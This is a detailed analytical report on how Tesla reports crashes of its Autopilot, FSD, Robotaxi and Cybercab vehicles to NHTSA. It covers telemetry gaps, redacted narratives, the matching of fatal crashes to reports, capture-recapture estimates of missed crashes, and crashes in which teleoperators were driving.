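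Crash reports can also overcount. In its later batch of 510 Tesla crashes reported under the General Order, NHTSA excluded 50 because they were unrelated to Autopilot or the system was not fully engaged, and it could reach no conclusion on another 65. Some overcounting is expected because the rule requires companies to report unverified claims.

When a company doesn't report which type of system was engaged, NHTSA puts the crash in a third download called "Other", separate from the driver-assistance and ADS files. It also leaves reports out of its charts if the latest version lists the system as unknown. A researcher who uses only the two main files will miss some crashes that companies did report.

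### Human review

An employee then has to complete the report, since telemetry won't show, for example, whether the people in the other car went to hospital.

Tesla has described its manual work in a different inquiry, about FSD running red lights and committing other traffic violations. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gives Tesla's January reasons for needing more time. Keyword searches of its records had returned many irrelevant items, and staff had to read each one. They had 8,313 left and could review about 300 a day. Tesla expected to answer the detailed questions that followed at a rate of 10 incidents a week. In February, NHTSA granted another extension to give Tesla time to find each incident's logs, recorder data and video and convert them into a readable format.

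Tesla was asking for a favour, so it had reason to stress the burden. Finding red-light violations was also harder than finding an air bag record, because customers can describe them in many ways. But customer complaints about crashes pose the same difficulty. At 300 a day, a queue of 8,313 takes about 28 working days to clear, and a reportable crash near the end would be weeks overdue.

Crashes that Tesla learns of by telemetry should not create such a queue. NHTSA reviewed 510 General Order crashes from a period of about 13 months, or roughly nine a week. Its cost estimate allows two hours per report, so nine reports would take less than half of one person's working week. Tesla's fleet and its use of FSD have grown since, but the number of crashes to report is still small for a company of its size. Staff shortages would therefore be a poor explanation for reports that arrive months late.

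Filing errors can also distort the record. NHTSA uses details such as the vehicle identification number to tell whether two reports concern the same crash, so if the number is wrong or missing, one crash may look like two.

### Why a lost record does not excuse a missing report

Tesla can also get notice of a crash from customers, lawsuits, the press or the police. Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned during EA22002 relied mainly on customers' claims, and the General Order still applies to them. Tesla has telemetry in addition to these sources, which remain available when the telemetry fails.

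Tesla does learn of crashes in these other ways. In each report, Tesla gives the source of its notice. NHTSA's October 2025 letter listed some of the descriptions Tesla had used in late reports, including "Data Privacy Request", "E-mail request for data", "Employee Verbal Notification" and "NTSB", and asked Tesla to explain each one. A privacy request presumably means that an owner asked for their data and a Tesla employee then noticed the crash.

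NHTSA also gets information from outside the companies. For its traffic-violation inquiry, it had gathered 62 complaints, 14 General Order reports and 4 media reports by December 2025. Not all of these incidents were crashes, so the difference between 62 and 14 doesn't measure missing reports, though it does show how much drivers report voluntarily when something goes wrong.

Cases where the sources conflict are harder. Tesla must report a crash based on a driver's word alone, even if it received no record from the car. If it waited for its own data to confirm each claim, any crash whose data failed to transmit would go unreported. In the October letter, NHTSA asked Tesla what it does when telemetry does not corroborate a complaint or lawsuit.

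These other channels should work best for deaths, which attract police investigations, news coverage and lawsuits. A fatal crash that destroys the transmitter is therefore more likely to be reported late than not at all. Less severe crashes are the most likely never to be reported. For example, a cyclist may go to hospital with a broken collarbone after a crash that set off no air bag. If the driver deals only with an insurer and the police report doesn't mention FSD, Tesla may never learn of the crash. The public record would then be incomplete even though Tesla had complied with the rule.

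### Robotaxis

Tesla has far less excuse for missing a Robotaxi crash because it runs the service. It knows where its cars should be, and if one suddenly stops sending data, someone should find out why. Riders and safety monitors can also report a crash, and a teleoperator may be driving when it happens. NHTSA notes that ADS vehicles tend to have advanced recording and telemetry, and that companies can generally report their crashes promptly and in great detail.

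Tesla has reported Robotaxi contacts far too slight to set off an air bag. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), from a site that displays the agency's data, describes a Model Y that was carrying a monitor and one passenger when its side mirror touched a tow truck, injuring nobody. Another report on Platform Aeronaut describes a Robotaxi that touched a trailer hitch at 1:28 a.m. with a monitor but no passengers aboard. In Houston, according to ArenaEV, a teleoperator was guiding a Model Y out of a dead end when it went up a grassy slope and bumped a tree. These reports show that Tesla can detect and file small contacts, but not what proportion of them it files.

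As Tesla removes the monitors, it loses the person best placed to notice a scrape. If the car that touched the trailer hitch had been empty, Tesla would have had to learn of the contact from the car's sensors, a remote employee or someone who later inspected the damage.

Crashes could be hardest for Tesla to learn of when they involve privately owned Cybercabs. The same rules apply, but the car will be in a customer's garage rather than a Tesla depot, so Tesla may depend on the owner to mention a scrape that the sensors don't register.

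## Tesla's driver-assistance crash reports

Tesla has filed far more Level 2 crash reports than all other companies combined. NTSB's report on the two Ford BlueCruise crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), counts 2,439 from Tesla between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. One other carmaker filed 99, another filed 60, and the rest each filed a few dozen at most.

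Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) found the same share. Electrek merged NHTSA's current Level 2 file with the archive of older reports and kept only the latest version of each, which left 3,763 Tesla crashes as of July 2026. Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla's own data confirms* later counted 3,953. The total has probably passed 4,000 since then, because Tesla was reporting more than 200 crashes a month by the summer.

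Electrek counts 3,763 crashes, 826 of them in 2026. That leaves 2,937 through the end of 2025, about 500 more than the NTSB's count. Electrek's data includes some crashes from before July 2021 and covers several more months of releases, in which Tesla could have added late reports on 2025 crashes. The NTSB may also have excluded reports that Electrek kept. It noticed that NHTSA's charts showed 31 Ford crashes while the data files held 35 reports, and guessed that NHTSA had judged some of them not reportable. The published totals don't show which explanation is right, so any single figure for Tesla is approximate.

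### A rising count

Electrek compared Tesla's counts for the first half of each year, which rose from 180 in 2022 to 261 in 2023, 269 in 2024, 476 in 2025 and 826 in 2026. The 2026 figure is slightly low because NHTSA's release ended on 15 June. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) gave monthly figures of 135 for March, 207 for May, 209 for June and 236 for July, the highest so far. Lambert is Electrek's editor-in-chief and wrote most of its coverage of these files.

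Electrek warned that recent months are undercounted because reports arrive late, noting that the newest release had added 139 crashes to its earlier figure for May. Much of that increase probably occurred because NHTSA cuts off its monthly releases in the middle of the month, so the earlier release covered only the first half of May. In September, after at least one further release, Electrek's Fred Lambert still gave 207 for May, which suggests that few late reports for that month had come in.

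The reporting rule also changed in June 2025, when a tow-away alone stopped making a Level 2 crash reportable. The change can only have lowered Tesla's count, which still rose from 476 in the first half of 2025 to 567 in the second, so the real increase was probably somewhat larger. The change may matter less for Tesla than for makers that rely on owners' complaints, because Tesla's telemetry mostly picks up crashes that fire an air bag or a seat-belt pre-tensioner. But a crash that fired only the pre-tensioners and required a tow was reportable before the change and isn't now.

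A careful comparison would remove the tow-only crashes from the older reports, which record both towing and air bags. Electrek does not mention doing this for its published trend. Electrek and the NTSB both still wrongly list a tow-away among the current Level 2 criteria, so anyone who relies on them for the rule will miss the change in criteria.

Better reporting could also push the count up, since Tesla says it has fixed the fault behind its late reports. For illustration, if Tesla had been filing 80 percent of its reportable crashes and now files 95 percent, its count would rise by 19 percent with no increase in crashes. If Tesla also filed the older crashes it had missed, the effect would disappear, because Electrek sorts crashes by the month they happened. An improvement of that size would explain only a small part of the 73 percent rise between the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

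Most of the rise probably comes from more driving with the software on. Electrek thinks FSD is the likely source, since Tesla has promoted it heavily and recently dropped Autopilot from new cars. Nobody can confirm this from the public file, because Tesla withholds the software version.

### Deaths

Lambert found that four of the 236 crashes of July 2026 were fatal, killing seven people in all. Three of them died in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, where a Model 3 working as a rideshare car turned left across the path of a motorcycle. The police said the Tesla had failed to yield.

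Older totals cover different sets of crashes. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, among 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. Tesla Deaths' *Every Tesla Accident Resulting in Death*, a volunteer list built largely from news coverage, listed 772 deaths in November 2025. It attributed 65 of them to crashes with Autopilot on, including two with FSD. The list goes back to 2013 and records the country, so its total should differ from the General Order file's.

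Any death count based on Tesla's reports is a minimum. Tesla lists the severity of most crashes as "unknown", and these would include any crash whose victim died in hospital without Tesla's knowledge. The unknowns are more likely to come from telemetry, which doesn't record injuries, than from redactions. Electrek partly blames the redactions, but severity is a separate field that Tesla cannot withhold.

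### Why Tesla's share is so high

Teslas already accounted for about 70 percent of Level 2 crashes in NHTSA's data when the agency published its first summary in June 2022. Of the 392 crashes recorded by then, 273 involved Teslas and 90 involved Hondas, according to Nedelea's *NHTSA Shares ADAS Crash Data* (2022). NHTSA had no comment on how thorough each company's reporting was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most driver-assist crashes involved Teslas, new data show* (2022).

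The number of cars with Level 2 systems doesn't explain Tesla's share of the crash reports. The NTSB cites an industry study of nine carmakers, not including Tesla, which found that 54 percent of 2023 model-year vehicles had the lane centering that Level 2 needs. Together, those companies sell many more cars in the United States than Tesla does. Tesla may well lead in miles driven with the system on, as Electrek believes, but no carmaker has to publish that figure.

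The NTSB's explanation is that Tesla hears about more of its crashes. Telematics was the source for 83 percent of Tesla's reports. Ford's 35 reports came from very different places:

| How Ford learned of the crash | Reports |
|---|---|
| The driver or a representative | 16 |
| A complaint to NHTSA | 2 |
| Telematics | 2 |
| An NTSB inquiry | 1 |
| Ford's own search of social media | 1 |
| Another company developing automated driving | 1 |
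| Ford's own testing | 1 |
| Unknown | 11 |

Even the two telematics entries make Ford look better than it should. One involved a test vehicle, and in the other, according to its narrative, the driver had reported the crash.

Differences in telemetry alone can give one maker a much larger share of crash reports. If two makers each had 1,000 reportable crashes over the same mileage, but one learned of 900 and the other learned of 50, the first would account for about 95 percent of the reports even though their crash rates were identical.

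The NTSB's percentages allow a rough comparison without telemetry. They imply that about 415 Tesla reports came from complaints, lawsuits, the media and other sources. The rest of the industry filed about 430 reports, about 105 of them from telemetry, leaving about 325. Tesla would therefore still account for more than half of Level 2 reports if no company had telemetry. Its actual share would probably be higher, because an owner or a lawyer would have told Tesla about some of the crashes that its servers detected.

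Telemetry accounts for much of Tesla's lead in crash reports, but not all of it. Tesla drivers may use the software more or be quicker to mention it after a crash, and journalists certainly pay it more attention. Tesla's crash rate may also be higher, but the only direct evidence on this is Tesla's own published rates, examined in a later section.

The NTSB concluded that Level 2 crashes are "likely underreported" and recommended that NHTSA require telematics that alert manufacturers to reportable crashes. Its evidence mostly concerns companies such as Ford that lack the data, so the finding is weak evidence on whether Tesla reports the crashes it knows about.

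### What Tesla withholds

Tesla claims confidentiality in nearly every Level 2 report for all three fields that the General Order lets it protect. Electrek found that Tesla redacted the narrative in 99.9 percent of its reports in every year of the data, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none.

Electrek found that the narrative was redacted in all but two of the 3,953 Tesla reports. One of those two narratives was blank. In the other, on a 2023 crash in Onamia, Minnesota, Tesla wrote that it had added the crash by mistake and that neither Autopilot nor FSD was involved. The public file therefore contained no description by Tesla of any crash involving its driver-assistance software.

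After a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, Tesla said publicly that FSD was on but that the driver had pressed the accelerator and reached 73 mph. Those details suggested the driver was at fault, and Tesla withholds the equivalent details in other cases. Electrek took the Onamia report as a sign that Tesla publishes a narrative when it makes the company look good. That report is weaker evidence, because it is a single case and its narrative corrects a filing error, which a company would have no reason to keep secret.

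Tesla says it withholds its crash narratives because it would "suffer financial harm" if the information became public, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. That may be true, since a series of narratives about one software version would show rivals and customers where it fails. But other carmakers have the same worry and publish theirs. Electrek also reported that Tesla released the narratives of its first 17 Robotaxi crashes in May 2026, which makes it harder to argue that a plain account of a crash is a trade secret. A lawsuit has been filed to unseal the Level 2 narratives.

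The missing narratives also make it harder to catch errors elsewhere in a report. The NTSB could tell that telematics was the wrong source for one Ford crash only because Ford had left the narrative readable. A similar error in a Tesla report would go unnoticed. Readers also can't tell whether a Tesla hit someone or was hit for reasons unrelated to the software. In two of the fatal crashes that Electrek identified, in Florida and Arizona, the Tesla was stopped in a live highway lane when another vehicle rear-ended it. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, noted that Tesla had redacted the reasons for both stops and that the Dutch file on the software is also sealed.

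### Matching the redacted reports to known crashes

Senator Markey's office published a letter asking NHTSA why it lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes, but Tesla leaves several fields unredacted, including the city, month, vehicle, road type, time of day and speed before the crash. Since September 2026, Electrek has used these fields to match reports to fatal crashes that the local press had covered.

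For example, in July 2025 a vehicle that every local outlet called "a sedan" struck and killed a motorcyclist at an intersection in Moraine, Ohio. Electrek looked for a Tesla report with the same city, month, kind of collision and outcome, and found one for a 2024 Model X. Tesla had logged the time as 00:09 Coordinated Universal Time, which is 8:09 p.m. in Ohio, and the police had put the crash at about 8:15. Electrek then checked that Moraine had no other fatal motorcycle crash that month.

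This is a strong match. An unrelated crash that matched on everything else would still fall within six minutes of the police time only about 1 time in 120. The method should be less reliable in a big city, where several crashes a month may fit, or when the police give only a rough time.

Electrek listed nine confirmed cases as of 15 October 2026, each with at least one death. None of the public accounts had mentioned driver assistance.

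| Place | Public account | In Tesla's report |
|---|---|---|
| Clute, Texas | Car left the road and hit a pool complex; police suspected a medical episode | Verified engaged, 104 mph |
| Lake Mary, Florida | Truck hit a car stopped on I-4; troopers did not know why it had stopped | Verified engaged, 0 mph |
| Mesa, Arizona | Stationary car hit from behind on Loop 202 at 3 a.m. | Verified engaged, 0 mph |
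| Batavia, Illinois | Car turning left struck a pickup | Verified engaged during the turn |
| Moraine, Ohio | "A sedan" struck a motorcyclist | Verified engaged, 49 mph |
| Buena Vista Township, New Jersey | Car failed to stop at a stop sign | Verified engaged, 4 mph |
| Vinemont, Alabama | Car left the highway, hit two trees and burned | Verified engaged, 55 mph |
| Pattonsburg, Missouri | Car veered off I-35 into a guardrail | Reported engaged, 73 mph |
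| Vineland, New Jersey | Driver lost control and crossed the median | Verified engaged |

The list leaves out Upper Marlboro, which Lambert had matched in September. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported on three more cases in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

"Verified engaged" means that Tesla confirmed from its own data that the system was on. Because of the 30-second window, it doesn't always mean that the software was driving at the moment of impact. In the Clute case, Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* notes that neither Autopilot nor FSD would normally take a car to that speed on a residential street, so the driver may have pressed the accelerator, perhaps during a medical emergency. The logged speed may also be wrong. The narrative might explain what happened, but Tesla has redacted it.

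Electrek's project shows how much a filed report can hide, but its list of confirmed cases can't include a crash that Tesla never filed, because Electrek confirms each case by matching it to one of Tesla's reports. The Moraine case is some evidence that Tesla doesn't suppress fatal crashes whenever it thinks it can get away with it. Tesla reported that crash even though nobody outside the company seems to have known that the vehicle was a Tesla, let alone that its software was on.

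### Starting from the crash instead

To find missing reports, a researcher has to start with crashes known from police records, news stories or complaints, select the ones Tesla had to report, and check whether each one is in NHTSA's file.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of this kind. The nearest thing is one case from Electrek's list, the Vineland crash of 22 August 2026, which killed the driver of an oncoming SUV. Electrek saw the crash in the news and flagged it as missing from the federal data. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that it appeared in the next release. It was probably missing only because of the usual publication delay, since the earlier release ended in mid-August. Tesla did report the crash, but this is only one case, and a widely reported death is the kind of crash a company is least likely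 to miss.

Researchers would struggle to build a longer list of crashes to check. Police records are a poor source because officers seldom know which software was on. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) looked at Texas, where the crash form has a field for automation. Between March 2023 and July 2024, officers recorded some automation in 4,645 of the roughly two million vehicles in crashes (0.23 percent), and identified only 11 percent of these, about 510 vehicles, as Level 2.

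Owners' complaints to NHTSA are a more promising way to check Tesla's crash reports, since an owner usually knows whether FSD was on. But they need careful sorting because many may not involve a crash. When NHTSA opened its inquiry into FSD's traffic violations, it had 18 complaints about cars that crossed into opposing lanes or made similar errors, compared with 2 General Order reports.

### Estimating the missing crashes from two lists

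With a good second list, a researcher could also estimate how many crashes appear on neither list. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, put them back, and see what fraction of a second catch has marks.

Take some invented numbers. Tesla has filed 80 crashes of a certain kind, and a researcher has independently collected 50 that Tesla ought to have reported. Of those 50, 40 are also in Tesla's file, so Tesla filed 80 percent of the crashes that the researcher knows about. If those 50 are a fair sample, Tesla filed 80 percent of all such crashes, and the total is 80 divided by 0.8, which is 100. The general formula is

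total ≈ (crashes on list A × crashes on list B) ÷ crashes on both

or 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100. The two lists together contain 90 different crashes, so the estimate is that 10 appear on neither. With a sample of 50, chance alone leaves a fair amount of doubt. The data would fit coverage of anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent, or a total between 90 and about 119.

The formula assumes that a crash on the second list is no more likely than any other to be on the first. That assumption fails here because the news story that puts a crash on the researcher's list can also alert Tesla, and a news story counts as notice under the General Order. Ford, for example, reported that it learned of both fatal BlueCruise crashes from outside sources. A complaint to NHTSA can also reach the manufacturer, as two did in Ford's case.

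Suppose there were really 130 crashes, and Tesla filed reports on 40 of the 50 that attracted attention and 40 of the 80 that did not. Tesla's file would still contain 80 crashes and the researcher's list 50, with 40 on both. The formula would still estimate a total of 100 crashes and coverage of 80 percent, when Tesla had actually filed 62 percent. The estimate is too favourable because Tesla is more likely to know about crashes that the press covers, and the error would not be visible from the two lists.

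Entries copied from Tesla's reports are an even bigger problem when checking those reports against another list. The Tesla Deaths site, the obvious candidate for a second list of fatal crashes, includes cases its maintainers took from the General Order data. Any crash added that way is bound to be in Tesla's file as well.

Other errors make Tesla's reporting look less complete than it is. If the second list contains crashes that Tesla had no duty to report, such as tow-aways since June 2025, the researcher will count them as missing. The researcher may also fail to recognise a matching report because of redactions. NHTSA removes the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle number from the public file, and Tesla removes the narrative. In the first example, missing 8 of the 40 true matches would cut the estimated coverage from 80 percent to 64 percent.

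NHTSA could judge much better than an outside researcher whether Tesla's reports are complete, because it sees the full reports and can demand more from Tesla. It could check how many of the crashes Tesla learned of from owners and lawyers also produced a telemetry record. The two sources are not fully independent, since a severe crash is more likely to produce both a record and a lawsuit. But the comparison would show how often telemetry, Tesla's main source, misses a crash that someone else noticed, which no one can work out from the public file.

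## Tesla's Robotaxi crash reports

Tesla has filed a few dozen crash reports on its Robotaxis, few enough to read one at a time. It has filed about 4,000 on its driver-assistance systems. Since May 2026, Tesla has also let the public read its accounts of the Robotaxi crashes. Many of the reports cover minor scrapes, so they show how Tesla handles small crashes.

### The count

The total rose slowly for a year and then doubled in three months.

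| Press coverage | Crashes reported | Latest crashes included |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 7 | September 2025 |
| January 2026 | 9 | November 2025 |
| Mid-February 2026 | 14 | January 2026 |
| Mid-May 2026 | 17 | March 2026 |
| July 2026 | 22 | June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 43 | September 2026 |

The first total comes from Electrek's *Tesla reports another Robotaxi crash, even with supervisor*, and the February total from Claims Journal's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The latest comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), in Brad Munchen's newsletter Motorhead, which counted 19 crashes with a safety monitor aboard and 24 without one. The crashes without a monitor began in May 2026, with three a month from May through July, nine in August and six in September.

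The figure of 43 effectively covers crashes through the end of September. NHTSA's data runs about a month behind, so the mid-November release probably includes reports that Tesla filed up to mid-October. Tesla's reports on September crashes were due by then, but most of its reports on October crashes were not. The fleet was growing fast in autumn, so the next releases will probably add many crashes.

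The Cybercab had eight crashes on file by mid-November. Four happened in driverless service in Austin, at 5 mph or less. Loynds (2026) describes these four in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*: one Cybercab hit a pothole, another was struck by a car in a parking lot, a third was hit from behind in traffic, and the fourth crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the curb at 3 mph. All four are ADS crashes, so they are already among the 43, and they are probably four of the six in September.

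The other four Cybercabs had a test driver, and Tesla filed those crashes as Level 2. The total for Robotaxis and Cybercabs together is 47, because adding all eight Cybercab crashes to the 43 would count four of them twice.

### Tesla's reversal on the narratives

Until May 2026, Tesla claimed confidentiality for the narrative in every Robotaxi report. It was the only ADS operator to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, while Waymo, Zoox and others published detailed accounts. Tesla then refiled all its older reports without the claim, and NHTSA's next release contained 17 readable narratives.

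O'Kane (2026), in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, could not establish why Tesla had changed its mind. The narratives made Tesla look better than the count alone had, which may have been the reason. Another possible reason is that NHTSA's chief counsel was unlikely to accept the claims. Neither Tesla nor the agency has publicly explained the change.

Tesla has left the narratives readable in its later Robotaxi reports but not in its driver-assistance reports. In October 2026 Lambert found the usual redactions in the Vineland report. AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese account of the November release, says the narratives of the four crashes with a test driver in a Cybercab are redacted too. Tesla therefore published its description of an empty Cybercab dropping off a curb in Austin but withheld its description of a Cybercab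 with a test driver hitting a car at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. Technical secrecy is a poor explanation for the difference, since both vehicles were Cybercabs and a description of a crash at 53 mph need not reveal more about the software than one at 3 mph.

### What the 17 narratives describe

All 17 crashes happened in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026 and involved a Model Y with a monitor aboard. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) lists the narratives with their report numbers and speeds, which average 5.9 mph. The table groups the crashes by what happened.

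| What happened | Crashes | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Someone hit the Robotaxi while it stood still | 6 | An SUV, a car and a truck from behind; a pedicab; a motor scooter; a city bus |
| Someone hit it while it was moving | 2 | An SUV from behind at 2 mph; a car reversing the wrong way in a parking lot |
| The software drove into a fixed or parked object | 6 | A metal chain, a trailer hitch, a parked tow truck, an electrical pole, and a curb twice |
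| A teleoperator drove into an object | 2 | A metal fence at 8 mph; a construction barricade at about 9 mph |
| The Robotaxi and a dog collided | 1 | 27 mph; the dog ran away |

Two of the crashes, both in July 2025, caused minor injuries. In one, an SUV hit the Robotaxi from behind in a slip lane, and the safety monitor later sought medical evaluation. In the other, the teleoperator's collision with the fence, the car had no passengers, so the injured person was presumably the monitor.

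Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not the software's fault, and the table supports this, since the software drove into something in six of 17 cases. Tesla's teleoperators did so in two more, bringing the total for its software and staff to eight, the same number as other road users caused.

These are Tesla's own accounts, and they leave out details a police officer might ask about. For instance, Tesla doesn't explain in the slip-lane narrative why the car stopped and then crept forward while yielding. The SUV's driver may not have been looking, or may have expected the Robotaxi to go. Electrek also asked whether cautious driving invites this sort of collision.

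The narratives suggest that Tesla reports even minor crashes, because they include contacts as slight as a mirror brushing a trailer hitch. Tesla had to report the four crashes in which an SUV, a car, a truck or a bus hit a stationary Robotaxi only if the damage exceeded $1,000 or another reporting trigger applied. It listed all four as property damage.

The narratives can't show how many slight contacts Tesla never noticed, or noticed but valued below the reporting threshold. Cars without a safety monitor are a harder test of Tesla's reporting, and there is no list of their contacts to check its reports against.

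### Which earlier readings held up

Before May, readers had only the other fields, which gave the month, speed, object, car's movement and worst injury. Fortune (2026) and others divided an estimated 800,000 miles by the 14 crashes known in February and concluded that the Robotaxis crashed four to eight times as often as human drivers.

The narratives change how much of the 14-crash count reflects on the software, which drove into something in six of the crashes. Other road users caused another six, and the remaining two involved the dog and the fence. The narratives do not change the count itself or the arithmetic. Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxi' adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month* had pointed out that the human benchmark also includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

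Several crashes looked quite different once Tesla had described them:

- The file listed a collision with a cyclist in September 2025. A pedicab rider had clipped the mirror of a Robotaxi waiting at a red light.
- A collision with a fixed object at 17 mph sounded like the worst of the winter crashes. Uneven pavement had punctured a tire, and the tire touched a curb as the car pulled over.
- The fence crash had looked like a software failure that hurt someone, but a person was driving remotely.

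Electrek correctly inferred from the data fields that two Robotaxis had backed into objects in January, which the narratives identify as a pole and a curb. It was also right to suspect that many of the crashes were not Tesla's fault. Claims Journal could not tell whether any of the first 14 crashes involved a car without a monitor, and the narratives show that none did.

The fields could also be wrong. Electrek's February table listed the Robotaxi that hit the dog as both "stopped" and travelling at 27 mph. Tesla wrote in the narrative that the car was going straight ahead towards a green light. Without the narrative, a reader could see that the two entries conflicted but not which was wrong.

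Readable narratives also let outsiders spot a repeated failure. In September 2025, a Robotaxi in Austin turned into a parking lot entrance and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. In May 2026, one in Dallas did the same at 5 mph. Electrek noted the similarity in *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). The data fields alone show only two slow collisions with unspecified fixed objects.

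### Crashes with a teleoperator driving

In two of the first 17 crashes, a teleoperator was driving after the car's monitor had asked for help. In July 2025 the software would not move the car forward from the side of a street. The teleoperator sped up gradually, turned left across the street, mounted the curb and hit a fence. In January 2026 the monitor needed help with navigation, and the teleoperator drove straight ahead into a temporary barricade, scraping the front fender and a tire. O'Kane noted that Tesla had told lawmakers its remote staff may drive a car only below 10 mph. Both crashes happened below that speed.

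The third crash involving a teleoperator was in a Houston dead end in May 2026, when the car hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. By September there were five, according to Motorhead. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed when the teleoperator took over. Tesla didn't explain why the car needed a teleoperator in the other crash.

Tesla left the teleoperator out of the form's driver-type field in two of the five reports. These must be the fence and barricade reports, because the Houston report was the first in which Tesla entered a remote driver. Tesla's coding has therefore improved, and it has identified the teleoperator in all three later reports.

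In all five reports, Tesla also marked the automated system as "verified engaged". This can be consistent with a teleoperator driving, because a crash into a fence 15 seconds after the teleoperator takes over is still within the order's 30-second window. Until May, everyone outside NHTSA had only the data fields to go on, and anyone relying on them would still have attributed the fence crash to the software.

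The 30-second window may also leave out some teleoperator crashes. If a remote employee spends two minutes steering a stranded Robotaxi through a construction site and then hits a cone truck, the automated system has been off for longer than 30 seconds, so on a literal reading of the order Tesla doesn't have to report the crash. Tesla may well report such crashes anyway, and the Houston recovery could have been one of them. But the order is least clear about the longest stretches of remote driving, which presumably involve the most difficult situations.

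Electrek said that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports had ended in a collision, and Loynds repeated the point. That would be true of any set of crash reports, because an intervention that goes well doesn't produce one. Tesla doesn't publish how often its teleoperators drive, so five crashes could mean a high crash rate or a very low one.

### Reports that changed after filing

The slip-lane crash is the clearest example of Tesla raising a crash's reported severity. Tesla first reported it in August 2025 as property damage only. In December it filed a third version that raised the severity to a minor injury with hospitalization. Electrek called this a quiet upgrade and a delayed admission.

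The order required the new version because notice of hospital treatment starts its own five-day deadline. Whether the December report was late depends on when Tesla learned of the treatment, and that date isn't public. The injured person was Tesla's own safety monitor, so the company was well placed to find out. But the monitor reported the pain only after the crash, and people can take months to see a doctor or file a claim. NHTSA's October questions about the content of Tesla's reports might also have prompted the company to recheck them.

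Tesla seems to have been quicker with a similar claim a year later. In September 2026 a Robotaxi in Dallas carrying two riders drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one rider alleged that they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, shows that Tesla coded it as a minor injury with hospitalization. The report was public by November. An allegation is enough to require a report under the order, even though Tesla had only the rider's word for the injury and few people would call hitting a pothole a crash.

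Other corrections lowered the reported severity of a crash. Tesla originally reported that the fence crash and the September 2025 chain crash had each set off an air bag and required a tow, but later withdrew both claims for both crashes. Before the corrections, a researcher counting air bag deployments in the first seven Robotaxi reports would have found two, when there were none.

A correction can change whether a report looks late. Electrek's table says Tesla reported the July fence crash in August 2025. If an air bag deployed, the report was due within five days of Tesla learning of the crash, so an August filing was on time only if Tesla learned of it on 27 July or later. If no air bag deployed and no vehicle was towed, the monthly rule applied and the report was due by 15 August.

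The table also lists a December 2025 report date for the October trailer-hitch crash, a month after the monthly report was due. That is probably the date of a revised version, because NHTSA's report numbers rise over time and this report has a lower number than the one Tesla filed in November for that month's scooter crash.

Newer reports still contain errors. In a June 2026 crash in Austin, an SUV reversed into the front of a Robotaxi. Tesla wrote in the narrative that its car had stopped, but entered the car's movement as "Backing". Tesla may still correct this, so figures from NHTSA's first release of any month's crashes are best treated as provisional and cited with the release date.

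### Cybercabs with test drivers and the Bay Area service

The four supervised Cybercabs crashed in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah. Each had a steering wheel, pedals and a test driver, and Tesla's driver assistance was switched on. Their Level 2 classification is doubtful, because the order classifies a prototype by the level of automation the company intends it to reach, and Tesla designed the Cybercab only to drive itself. Tesla already reports crashes of Model Y Robotaxis with monitors as ADS crashes, including in Austin, where one of these Cybercabs crashed.

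Tesla could argue that the test cars run the same FSD (Supervised) that customers use, with a driver who is responsible throughout. That would also explain how it can test in Pennsylvania, where it has no permit to run automated vehicles. NHTSA has not published a view on these cars.

Whether a Cybercab is classified as Level 2 affects which of its crashes become public, because Tesla doesn't have to report minor crashes under Level 2. Loynds lists the Tampa crash as property damage, so if Tesla had to report it, an air bag probably deployed in one of the vehicles.

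This also undermines a conclusion that Electrek drew from the eight crashes. In a passage reproduced in AutoSpies' *Tesla's Cybercab Is Already Racking Up The Crashes* (2026), Electrek contrasted the driverless crashes, none above 5 mph, with the one at 53 mph under a test driver, and suggested that speed was the program's biggest limitation. That may be true, but the reporting rule would produce much of the contrast by itself, because it requires reports of trivial contacts from the driverless cars and only of the more serious crashes from the supervised ones. Two of the supervised crashes were also slow. The one in Austin, which sent someone to hospital, happened at 5 mph, and the one in Lehi happened at 11 mph.

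The San Francisco Bay Area service also falls under the Level 2 rule, and that classification is much less open to dispute. A human driver operates each car, and Motorhead noted in late November 2026 that Tesla still couldn't offer paid driverless rides in California.

The Bay Area fleet was once most of what Tesla presented as its robotaxi business. In January 2026, Musk put the combined fleet in Austin and the Bay Area at 500 vehicles, according to Claims Journal. A month later, Electrek estimated that about 42 were active in Austin. Even if Musk counted idle cars, roughly nine in ten of the vehicles were probably in the Bay Area. The 14 crashes that made the news in February all came from the small Austin fleet.

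### Incidents that no report covers

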